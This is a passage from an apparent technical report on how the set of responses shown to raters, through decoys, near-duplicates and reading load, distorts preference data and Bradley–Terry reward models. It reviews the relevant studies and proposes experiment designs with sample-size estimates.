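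Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a general version for the correlated probit model, in which the values that a randomly drawn rater puts on the responses follow a joint normal distribution, so someone who likes one response may also tend to like another. For any three or more responses, infinitely many different patterns of averages and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities. First choices from sets of three determine a single pattern, apart from an arbitrary shift and scale. So although larger choice sets distort the estimates of a model that assumes IIA, they are necessary for fitting a model without that assumption.

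Reward modelling has been slow to adopt richer models. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), for instance, presents a reward model for choices in which a rater may reject every response. It keeps IIA as an acceptable approximation and notes that correlated alternatives would require a richer error structure.

### Arrow's condition is about the voting rule

Two different conditions are called IIA, and they are often confused. This report uses the psychologist Duncan Luce's condition, which is a claim about how people choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition applies to the procedure that combines people's preferences. A voting rule satisfies Arrow's condition when its order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.

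Luce and Arrow each defined a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's version by construction, but fitting it to raters who disagree violates Arrow's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback fails the condition, while Xu and colleagues object that it assumes the condition. An appendix to *Jackpot!* points out that the two papers use different definitions, and both claims are correct.

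Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats red by three to two. Green is nobody's favourite, and adding it doesn't change how anyone ranks red against blue. But if head-to-head wins are counted over all three pairs, red has 7, blue has 6 and green has 2. Red overtakes blue because all five people prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green.

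This count is the Borda score, and Bradley–Terry rewards put the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof using a property that Han and Xu found in split-pair fits, which is that each response's average predicted win rate matches its observed one. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must be in Borda order. When the raters disagree in ways the model can't represent, the averages still match, but they now depend on which other responses are in the data. For the five people, the fitted model predicts that 58% prefer red to blue, but the actual share is 40%.

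To test this in a trained model, Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 pairwise comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them, and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, against the reward. With only red and blue in the data, the language model put almost no probability on red. With green added, it put almost all of its probability on red. The simulated raters compared only two colours at a time, so collecting comparisons in pairs doesn't prevent this kind of reversal.

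The test was small. Each response was a single word, and the prompt also changed to list either two or three colours. Training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the language model could learn to produce only the highest-scoring colour. The researchers measured the trained language model's output rather than the reward scores, although the theorem implies that the scores reverse too.

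Their proposed replacement is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over responses that no other set beats in expected majority votes. If one response wins every head-to-head comparison, the lottery gives it a probability of one. In the experiment, a language model trained with a method that approximates the lottery kept choosing blue whether or not green was an option. When preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the probability, whereas the model trained on a reward settled on one colour arbitrarily.

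Red isn't obviously the wrong answer, though. Nobody ranks it last, while two people out of five rank blue last. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the Borda rule favours breadth of acceptability, so it picks a compromise over an option that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Someone building a general assistant might want that. Arrow also proved that with three or more options, no deterministic rule can satisfy his independence condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one voter a dictator. It is harder to defend a result that depends on how many copies of an answer the sampler happened to produce.

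### Weighting responses by how different they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding copies of a response can by itself change the winner, again with pairwise data. They use three groups of raters, each following its own Bradley–Terry model.

| Group | Share of raters | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
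| 2 | 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Over all raters, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. A's win rates against the other two sum to 1.09 and B's sum to 1.00, so A gets the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of C raises A's sum by 0.45 to 1.54 and B's by 0.64 to 1.64. B now gets the highest reward, although the copy adds no information about the raters' preferences.

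Procaccia and colleagues want an estimator whose rewards barely change when a near-duplicate response is added to the data, and that gives the near-duplicate almost the same reward as the original. They achieve this by changing how much weight each response gets.

1. Represent each response as a point in space, for example with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
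2. Choose a region that stands for all possible responses, and assign each spot in it to the nearest response in the data. The weight of a response is the fraction of the region assigned to it.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model as usual, but multiply each pair's loss by the weights of its two responses.

With $w(x)$ for the weight of response $x$ and $p(x_1\succ x_2)$ for the observed share of raters who prefer $x_1$, the estimate is

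$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\;-\sum_{x_1,x_2}w(x_1)\,w(x_2)\,p(x_1\succ x_2)\log\frac{e^{r(x_1)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+e^{r(x_2)}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

The last term, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps the scores from growing without limit.

In the paper's illustration, the region is a unit square with responses at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response very close to the third gives those two weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 the third had alone, and the other two responses lose little. In the example with A, B and C, the two copies of C would each get half of C's weight, and A would stay ahead of B, at 1.09 to 1.00, and still rank first. The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, so it is still a Borda rule, but ten versions of an answer count roughly as one.

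Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted fit on descriptions of Paris. The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers built one dataset with extra near-duplicates and one without. The ordinary fit gave romance the highest average reward without the extra near-duplicates and art the highest with them. With the weighted fit, each topic's reward was roughly the same in both datasets. Like Xu and colleagues' experiment, this one used a single prompt and no human raters. Procaccia and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice, and that real answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply by topic.

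The method has several drawbacks. The embedding has to reflect what raters care about, because the proof assumes that responses close together in the space have similar rewards for every rater. Two answers that differ by one wrong digit could have nearly identical embeddings but deserve very different scores. Someone must also choose the region of possible responses. The Paris test used a unit cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results, but the space has so many dimensions that a developer would probably have to estimate the weights by sampling. A response unlike all the others gets a large weight, even if it is unusual because it is nonsense.

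The theory also assumes that raters compare every pair of responses many times, but a sampled response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and comparing the clusters, but this leaves open how to choose them.

Weighting doesn't fix every problem in this section, either. It wouldn't correct favourite-only data in Xu and colleagues' three-response case, because every pair involving $y_3$ already gives the wrong ratio of 4/3, and reweighting pairs that agree changes nothing. It also doesn't guarantee that blue stays ahead of red when green is added, because green is a different answer, not a copy.

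It can't recover how strongly raters feel, either, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can do so from pairwise data alone. For example, suppose every rater in one population prefers B to A with odds of 2 to 1. In a second population, half the raters prefer B with odds of 100 to 1 and the other half prefer A with odds of about 1.9 to 1. A wins exactly a third of the comparisons in both populations, but the average gap between the raters' scores for B and A is 0.69 in the first and 1.98 in the second. No number of comparisons between A and B would distinguish the two populations.

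## How a weak or extreme response could change the ranking of the others

In the examples so far, every rater's preferences stayed fixed and the choice set only changed how their votes added up. But experiments with shoppers suggest that adding a third product can change people's preference between the other two, even if hardly anyone buys the third. If a weak or extreme response does the same to a rater, the ranking is distorted before anyone fits a model to it.

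Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Response A is two accurate sentences explaining that most adults can, within the dose limit for each drug. Response B gives the same answer in four paragraphs, with links to two health services. Raters who see only these two split evenly. The effect of adding a third response, C, depends on what kind of response it is.

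### A flawed copy of B

Let C be a copy of B with one paragraph repeated and one link broken. C is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A, because it still has detail and a source that A lacks. Researchers call C the decoy, B the target, and A the competitor. The attraction effect is a rise in the target's share when the decoy is added, so B should gain on A.

In 1977 Duncan Luce called regularity the only general property of choice that no experiment had contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto contradicted it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 business students to choose a car, a restaurant, a beer, a lottery, a camera film and a television set, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy that favoured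 the cheaper beer, such as a third brand at $1.80 rated 40, and others saw one that favoured the more expensive beer.

Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys, but the target's share rose by 9.2 percentage points on average. The gain was 16 points for television sets and 2 for lotteries. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

The effect was much smaller when Huber and colleagues compared students with themselves. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. Excluding the few choices that went to a decoy, 109 of 541 choices differed between the two sessions. In 69 of these, the student picked the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40, only when it was absent. Most of the changes therefore look like ordinary inconsistency, with a net shift of 29 choices toward the target when the decoy was present.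 Huber and colleagues suspect that students partly repeated their earlier answers, which would hide some of the effect.

One of several explanations they considered is that a decoy widens the range of the attribute on which the target is weak. The beers' ratings run from 50 to 70 without the decoy and from 40 to 70 with it, so the expensive beer's lead of 20 points looks smaller. Decoys of this kind worked best, adding 13 points to the target's share. But if range were the whole explanation, a decoy rated 30 should have worked better than one rated 40, and it didn't.

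Another explanation is that people compare options two at a time and count wins. If B clearly beats C, but neither A and B nor A and C has a clear winner, then B has one win and A has none. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, propose that people actively look for such easy wins to simplify the task.

Huber and colleagues also suggested that people take the decoy's presence as a sign that similar options are popular. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) tested this in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* and found support for it. This explanation could fairly easily apply to raters. Two of the three responses on the screen have four paragraphs and links, so a rater might infer that the developers want this kind of answer, without noticing that C is a worse copy of B.

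### What a decoy does to the fitted scores

A decoy, C, can raise B's score even if it doesn't change any rater's preferences. Suppose half the raters like short answers and rank A first, while the other half like long ones and rank A last. Suppose also that 95% of all raters rank B above C. Raters then split evenly between A and B, and between A and C.

The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this. If A and B have equal scores and B beats C 95% of the time, A must also beat C 95% of the time. Huber and colleagues made the same point about any model that places options on a single scale. The fitted model only matches each response's average win rate, as in the example with the three colours. It gives B a score of 0.66, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.66, so it predicts that 66% of raters prefer B to A, although the true figure is still 50%.

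A higher fitted score for B is therefore not evidence of an attraction effect. Testing for one requires using the raw verdicts to compare the share of raters who put B above A when C is on the screen with the share who do so when C is absent.

First-choice data has the opposite problem. A rater who misses the broken link and the repeated paragraph sees C as a near-duplicate of B, so B and C split the votes that B would have received alone. If B starts with half the first choices and the split is even, B loses 25 points among these raters. If B gains 9.2 points among the raters who notice the flaw, as in the 1982 experiment, its overall share rises only when fewer than about 27% of raters miss the flaw.

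### A far longer response

C could also be a 2,000-word essay with 30 sources. It isn't worse than B, and some raters will want it, but it makes B the middle option. *Social Decoys* describes the compromise effect as a shift in preference toward the option that looks like a compromise once an extreme third option is added, so B should gain on A. If C were just the word "Yes", A would be in the middle and should gain on B instead.

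The usual explanation is that people weigh an option's disadvantages more heavily than its advantages, and the middle option has no large disadvantage. B is a little long next to A and a little thin next to the essay, while A looks very thin next to the essay. A middle option is also easy to justify, which may matter to raters who have to explain their rankings.

*Social Decoys* reports seven experiments with 6,312 participants on hiring, a task somewhat closer to rating responses than shopping is. In the first, participants imagined choosing a consultant and looked at two or three candidates together. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to hire each one and gave each an hourly wage. One candidate was warm but less competent, and another was competent but less warm. Across the experiments, compromise decoys raised the relative preference for the candidate they were meant to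 help when that candidate went against a stereotype, and flawed copies often did too. A warm but less competent man is one such candidate.

The design may have strengthened the effect. In the first experiment, participants scored the decoy before the other two because the researchers wanted it to act as an anchor. The researchers also showed warmth as a row of hearts and competence as a row of stars, because earlier research suggested that decoys work only when people can read the qualities as numbers.

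### A very bad response

If response C is a garbled paragraph about something else, it could change how raters see A and B in two ways. A contrast effect could make both look better, because judgments move away from whatever surrounds an item. A range effect could make A and B seem closer in quality, because a given difference looks smaller when the set covers a wider range. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) gives the example that a tepid bucket of water and a warm one seem more alike to someone who has just put a hand in a hot one.

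On a slider, A and B might score 60 and 68 on their own but 80 and 84 next to the garbled paragraph. Their order should stay the same, since raters compare both with the same thing. *Social Decoys* mentions a study of contrast between people, in which interviewers' ratings of an MBA applicant varied with the ratings of applicants they had seen earlier that day.

A change in the gap between two responses matters more for collections that record scores, because rankings don't record the size of the gap. Under Kirk and colleagues' 5-point tie threshold, a gap that shrinks from 8 points to 4 would turn B's win into a tie. A collection that records how strong each preference is would have a similar problem if "much better" became "slightly better".

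A range effect can change the order when C is extreme in only one respect. The 2,000-word essay makes the difference in length between A and B look trivial, so A loses most of the credit for being short. The compromise effect predicts the same shift toward B. To tell the two apart, we could use a 2,000-word C with no sources. B would no longer be the middle option in sources, and C would be worse than both A and B, so of the compromise, attraction and range effects, only the range effect would predict a gain for B.

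### Do decoys work without numbers?

Almost all the early evidence for the attraction effect comes from options described by two numbers. Frederick and colleagues suspected that the numbers were responsible and ran 38 studies to test this. The effect appeared in four of the five studies that described every quality only with a number, and in two of the five that added a picture, a verbal description or something to experience to the numbers. It was not significant in any of the 27 studies where people could taste, touch, look at or read about at least one quality without being given a number for it.

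In one comparison of television sets, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a number. When participants saw a sample image instead, the decoy lowered the target's share from 53% to 35%. A repeat with about 4,000 web users again found that the decoy raised the target's share with numbers, but found no effect in either direction with images.

The test most relevant to language models used frozen orange juice. The target cost $1.20 a can and the competitor $2.00. When the juices had numerical quality ratings, adding a decoy that was slightly cheaper and much worse raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. In a second experiment, Frederick and colleagues kept the prices but replaced the ratings with descriptions, such as "Medium fresh-orange character mingled with faint processed-orange taste". The target's share was then 26% without the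 decoy and 22% with it. They also tried to replicate a study of restaurants described in short phrases, which had reported a rise from 38% to 61%. With about 200 people, they got 47% without the decoy and 49% with it.

Some of the participants who read about the juices also turned each description into a score out of 100. The average scores were fairly close to the original ratings of 70, 50 and 30, but only 10% of people came within 10 points on all three. People disagreed about how good a juice was after reading the same sentence, so an option with a clearly lower rating may not seem clearly worse to every reader.

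Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar conclusion. They tried to produce the effect 91 times, across 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results, significantly fewer than expected if the effect were real and robust. When the products were presented with meaningful verbal descriptions or pictures, they found the effect no more often than chance would produce.

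Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that the effect weakens when people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, have trouble seeing that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the qualities, or strongly like or dislike the decoy (as summarised by Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025, in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*). Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, is similarly unsurprised that the effect vanishes when other reasons for choosing matter more or when people are unlikely to notice that the decoy is worse. He maintains that properly designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the qualities.

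The attraction effect can be absent even when those conditions are met. Rath and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Trendl and others that used films, met all of the conditions in the reply, and found an effect of almost exactly zero. Their explanation is that many options used as decoys don't function as decoys. They propose first testing the options in pairs to check that people choose the target over the decoy nearly every time but split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy. If the competitor also beats the decoy, both main options have one win and neither gains an advantage. In their experiments, star shapes that passed this check produced an attraction effect, while rectangles that passed it only weakly produced none in the same triangular layout.

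Some studies have also found evidence of the effect when options were not described with written numbers. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) showed options as points in scatterplots and found good evidence of the effect in two crowdsourced experiments, while a third was inconclusive. Devine et al. (2025) found it in 3.6 million wine purchases in UK grocery shops, but it changed preferences by only about 1%.

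### What this means for written responses

The reply by Huber and colleagues and the criticism of their work both imply a weak attraction effect, or none, for language-model responses. Raters have to infer accuracy, clarity and usefulness by reading, and they weigh these qualities differently. For example, a doctor and a worried parent might disagree about whether B's extra paragraphs are an advantage.

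Copying B to make C does favour the effect, because most of the words match and a repeated paragraph is easy to spot. Comparing the two is closer to proofreading than to judging quality. Responses sampled from one model often closely resemble each other too. But a flaw that every rater notices will probably also make C lose to A, and C would then no longer be a decoy by Rath and colleagues' check.

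Raters can see a response's length and number of links before they read it, but not its accuracy. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* distinguishes visual qualities that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that they don't, such as colour. Length and number of links belong to the first group. In 1982, Huber and colleagues expected that more options, or more qualities per option, would make a decoy's inferiority harder to recognise, but that range effects might even grow, because people pick up ranges in a quick scan. So a very long response seems more likely than a subtly flawed one to change a rater's order of A and B, though nobody has shown this for responses.

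Any effect should also be largest when raters find two responses about equally good. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that researchers have studied the attraction effect only in people who were nearly indifferent between the two main options. In preference data, raters already contradict themselves most often on such pairs.

### When the third response teaches the rater something

Suppose response A is two sentences long and doesn't say that people with a stomach ulcer should avoid ibuprofen. Response B says so in its third paragraph, but a rater reading quickly might miss it. Now add response C, which opens with the ulcer warning. The rater goes back, sees that B has the warning and A doesn't, and ranks B above A.

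This choice-set effect violates IIA, but it is a correction rather than a bias because the rater now knows more. A developer would want the new verdict. An experiment that only counts how often the order changes would treat the change as a rater error.

Extra information can also mislead. Suppose B and C both state that adults must leave four hours between the two drugs, which is wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject may take their agreement as evidence against A, in which case adding C makes the ranking of A and B less accurate.

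We could tell information from a decoy effect by giving raters the fact that C contains without showing them C. If a note about ulcers next to A and B shifts the order as much as C does, C's position relative to B did not cause the shift. We could also have an expert judge A and B alone, with references and plenty of time, and check whether C moves ordinary raters toward or away from the expert's order. Removing C and asking the same rater again is a weaker test. A rater who learned something from C should keep the new order, but so might one who remembers the earlier answer, as Huber and colleagues' students seem to have done.

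### When the list is too long to read properly

A rater who ranks nine responses of 250 words each has 2,250 words to read and 36 pairs to keep consistent. Many people would skim, sort the responses into good, middling and bad, and spend little effort on the order within each group. A and B would then often be in the same group.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer B, the longer response, when they see only A and B. In a list of nine, suppose 40% of raters put both in a "good" group without comparing them closely, while the other 60% still prefer B at the same rate. If the 40% order the two at random, B's share falls to 62% (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50). If they put the longer one first because it looks more thorough, B's share rises to 82%. If they put the one that was quicker to read first, B's share falls to 42% and A ranks above B. These shifts can happen without a decoy, because they depend on how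 much there is to read and what raters do when they run out of patience.

The clearest way to separate reading load from attraction is to change which response C copies. If attraction is at work, a flawed copy of A should help A, whereas the effect of reading load doesn't depend on which response C resembles. The table gives the predicted change in B's share, starting from 70%. The on-screen order also has to vary, because a decoy that always comes last puts its target in the middle, as Frederick and colleagues note about their orange-juice test.

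| Shown with A and B | Attraction effect | New information | Reading load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flawed copy of B | B gains | B gains if raters had missed its ulcer warning | Some shift, in either direction |
| A flawed copy of A | A gains | No change | Little change, because the copy is short |
| A note about ulcers, with no third response | No change | B gains | No change |
| A response on another subject, as long as B | No change | No change | About the same shift as a flawed copy of B |

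Each row needs its own group of raters, plus a group that sees only A and B. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of 9.2 points, the size in the 1982 experiment, requires about 350 raters per group, each giving one verdict. Detecting a shift of one point, closer to what Devine et al. found for wine, requires about 33,000 per group.

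## What experiments with human readers show

A controlled test could use the ibuprofen responses, where A is the short answer and B the long one. We would randomly assign each rater to see {A, B}, {A, B, C} or {A, B, D}, where C is the flawed copy of B and D is a flawed copy of A. Each rater would rank all the responses shown, and we would compare the share of each group that puts B above A.

The usual decoy experiment, which *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapts for language models, compares choices between two options with choices among three. A third group, shown a decoy for the other option, helps separate attraction from the effect of reading more responses. Attraction should shift the choices of the two groups that read three responses in opposite directions, so the gap between them should be about twice the shift from one decoy.

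Raters should rank every response, because the share who choose each one as their favourite can change even when no one's preferences do, as happened when "feline" was added alongside "cat". If raters have fixed preferences and rank every response, the share who rank B above A is the same in all three groups, however much the raters disagree.

### Keeping other influences out

A and B need to stay in the same places on the screen, because position may shift verdicts as much as a decoy would. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second of two responses by 5.1%. The paper suggests that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The effect of position could be larger with longer rows of options. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson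 in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The third response should come first on half of the prompts, so that B isn't always in the middle.

Fatigue may also affect rankings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that paid workers in managed production systems supply most preference labels, and it proposes an audit of whether their working conditions distort the data. Raters who rank three responses per task read more than raters who compare two, so experiments should give both groups similar amounts of total reading, not the same number of tasks.

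Some tasks should also have an obvious answer, to catch raters who aren't reading. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, and some pairs were identical. The identical pairs got the top score of 5 in 46 of 48 judgments and never less than 4. Researchers could also collect similarity scores before the main test to confirm that raters see C as a version of B.

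### Why counting reversals misleads

A simpler test would show the same rater {A, B, C} and later {A, B, D}, and count how often the rater reverses the order of A and B. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses this count on language models acting as judges. With people, most of the reversals could be noise.

A rater who prefers A to B 70% of the time, whatever else is on the screen, will pick A and then B, or B and then A, in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of repeats. An experiment in which 42% of her verdicts reversed when D replaced C would therefore show no choice-set effect.

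A real effect can lower the number of verdicts that differ. If D raises a rater's chance of preferring A from 70% to 80%, her verdicts differ in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, below the 42% expected from noise alone.

We can't calculate the noise floor from the group's overall split either. If 70 of 100 raters always prefer A and the other 30 always prefer B, the split is again 70 to 30, but no rater changes their verdict. The only way to measure the noise floor is to repeat some tasks unchanged with the same raters.

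The rough estimate of one change in three comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They changed 32% of their judgments, which is the rate we would expect if every rater preferred one response in each pair 80% of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 43%. The scale also had a midpoint, "about the same", and moving to it counted as a change, so outright reversals may be rarer than 32%.

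Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* also judged some pairs twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time. They gave the same score both times in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. These similarity judgments vary about as much as preference judgments do.

The direction of reversals is more informative than their number. If it makes no difference whether C or D is on the screen, changes from A to B should be about as common as changes from B to A. Only a surplus in one direction, like the net shift among the students in Huber and colleagues' study, is evidence of an effect.

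### How many judgments it takes

With separate groups of raters, the number of judgments needed per group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that put B above A in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift.

| True shift | Judgments per group, one per rater | Judgments per group, 20 per rater |
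| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 19,100 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3,050 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 750 |
| 50% to 65% | 170 | 325 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because verdicts from one person resemble each other. A rater who likes long answers will tend to choose the long one on every prompt, so her 20 verdicts carry less information than 20 verdicts from different people. If each rater gives $m$ verdicts with correlation $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. The table uses $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.05$, which makes the factor 1.95, but the true correlation could be higher.

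Showing each rater all three kinds of choice set, on different prompts, would remove most of this penalty, because her taste for long answers would affect every condition equally. But seeing decoys on some prompts might change how she reads the others.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Three groups of 1,560 judgments come to about 4,700, far fewer than the 300,000 choices Zhang and colleagues collected in their survey of 15,000 people.

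### No direct test so far

Six searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that randomly varied the choice set for human raters of language-model responses. Such an experiment may still exist, because the searches covered only arXiv and the large laboratories publish little about how they collect preferences.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged sets of other kinds of text, or rated language-model responses only two at a time. We can't use either to estimate how often a third response changes a ranking in preference data.

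### Decoys among medical articles

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, used a design close to the one above, with search results about COVID-19 treatments. They analysed data from 540 people without medical training, 45 in each of 12 conditions. Each person was given one question, such as whether hydroxychloroquine can treat COVID-19, and worked through four pages of search results. On each page, they opened at least three articles and rated each one's credibility after reading it.

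The top three results on a page included a correct article and a target article that contained misinformation. In the decoy conditions, the third result was the decoy, an obviously false article on the same subtopic as the target. In the control conditions, it was a random article. The researchers also added institutions and statistics to the target's summary to make it look better than the decoy. The decoy appeared above the target in half of the conditions and below it in the other half.

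If the decoy worked, people would find the target more credible when the decoy was present. This table gives the target's average rating without and with the decoy.

| Topic | All participants | No prior knowledge | Prior knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood-pressure drugs (ACE inhibitors and ARBs) | 3.95, 3.98 | 3.91, 3.98 | 4.03, 4.00 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 3.68, 3.62 | 3.97, 3.40 | 3.43, 3.97 |
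| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.96, 4.01 | 3.97, 3.89 | 3.95, 4.22 |

Across all participants, the decoy made no significant difference on any topic. If the reported test statistics are correct, a rise of much more than 0.3 points is unlikely.

Among the subgroups in the table, only the two hydroxychloroquine results are significant, and they go in opposite directions. When the decoy was present, participants with prior knowledge rated the target 0.54 points higher, and those without prior knowledge rated it 0.57 points lower. Liu and He count only rises as decoy effects, so they report none in the second group. Their measure of prior knowledge is also odd. They asked participants a question about the topic before the study and counted anyone who answered yes or no as having prior knowledge, and anyone who answered "not sure" as lacking it.

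Liu and He also looked at participants who opened the decoy before the target. For the blood-pressure drugs, these participants gave the target an average of 4.44, against 3.95 in the control group. But people chose what to open after seeing the page, and those who open an obviously false article may be more trusting than others. The control averages in this comparison are also identical to those for the whole control group on all three topics, which suggests that the researchers filtered only the decoy group. Among participants who opened all three top articles, scores rose only for monoclonal antibodies.

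That makes 12 subgroup comparisons. Three showed a significant rise and one a significant fall. Chance alone would produce about 0.6 significant results if the comparisons were independent. But they overlap, and each participant could rate a target on each of four pages, so ordinary t-tests would report an effect too often. Liu and He conclude that decoys do influence people, depending on the context. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the comparison with the most participants showed no effect and the smaller ones gave conflicting results.

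The experiment recorded how credible people found the target, without asking them to rank it against the correct article. A decoy that made both articles look better would raise the target's rating without changing their order. Participants also read the articles on separate pages, whereas raters of language-model responses usually see them side by side.

### Decoys in search results

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for naturally occurring decoys in logs from three laboratory studies, in which 103 people in total carried out search tasks on Chinese search engines. They counted a document as having a decoy if a similar but much less relevant document appeared within five places of it. Outside assessors had judged the documents' relevance. They compared these target documents with control documents, which resembled a target but had no decoy nearby.

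The raw figures differed significantly in only one of the three datasets. In the oldest, people clicked on 13.9% of documents in both groups. Chen and colleagues then fitted regressions that controlled for a document's position on the page, the task and the person. With a decoy present, the odds of a click were 1.4, 1.2 and 2.4 times as high in the three datasets, and people also rated the target as more useful.

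Those regressions don't control for relevance, which is a serious gap. A target has to be at least two levels more relevant than its decoy, so on a four-level scale it must come from the top two levels. A control document only has to be within two levels of some target, so it can come from any level. Targets are therefore probably more relevant than controls on average, and people click on relevant documents more often, with or without a decoy. Documents that nobody clicked on got a usefulness score of zero, so the usefulness result isn't independent evidence.

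The two studies also differ on who is susceptible. In the search logs, people who knew less about a topic gave higher usefulness scores to documents with a decoy. In the medical experiment, when participants were grouped by knowledge, the only significant rise was among people who knew more.

Chen and colleagues also summarise a 2018 experiment by Eickhoff that is closer to preference collection, because crowd workers judged documents in a rating interface. When workers saw one relevant document next to two irrelevant ones, one distinctly worse than the other, they tended to rate the better irrelevant document as more relevant than they otherwise would. This is the clearest sign that a decoy can affect people who judge text for pay. However, the effect was on ratings, and the relevant document could have stayed on top throughout.

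### Ranking five translations at a time

Machine translation researchers collected long rankings from people well before language-model developers did. WMT, a machine translation conference, compares competing systems every year. According to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), its raters used to see a source sentence, a reference translation and the outputs of five randomly chosen systems, and rank the outputs from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave up to ten pairwise results, and a system's score depended on how often it beat the others.

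A score like this depends on the opponents, even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose a system beats weak rivals 80% of the time and strong rivals 40% of the time. It scores 70% if three quarters of its opponents are weak, and 50% if only one quarter are. Choosing opponents at random evens out these differences over many rankings, but they can distort a comparison based on few.

Random selection also amounts to an experiment that nobody has run on language-model responses, because it places the same two systems among different rivals by chance. With ten systems, a given pair appears together in 22% of the sets of five, and a particular third system joins them in 37.5% of those. Detecting whether the third system's presence shifts how often one of the pair ranks above the other from 50% to 55% would take about 3,300 rankings that contain the pair, or about 15,000 rankings in all.

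The result might not carry over to language-model responses. WMT raters had a reference translation to check against, which should make their judgments depend less on the other candidates. Translations of one sentence are also short and similar to one another. A system that produces a decoy for one sentence may produce the best translation of the next, so an average over sentences could hide effects in both directions.

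*Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018) offers an indirect check on whether items shown together distort each other's scores. In its method, raters see five translations of the same sentence together and score each one. The paper used German–English data from WMT's 2016 campaign to compare the resulting order of ten systems with the official order, which came from direct assessment, a method that scores each translation separately. The five-at-a-time method matched the official order better than a repeat of direct assessment with the same number of judgments. It should have done worse if neighbouring translations had badly distorted the scores. But the comparison concerns averages over many sentences, and the method also updates its estimates as judgments arrive, so the display isn't the only difference.

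WMT has since given up five-way ranking. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) lists several formats the campaign has tried, including yes-or-no verdicts, scores for one translation at a time and the marking of individual errors. It attributes the changes to findings from previous years, which may not have concerned choice-set effects. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that raters in 2025 used Error Span Annotation, typically on 18 systems per language pair.

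### When the previous task affects the next

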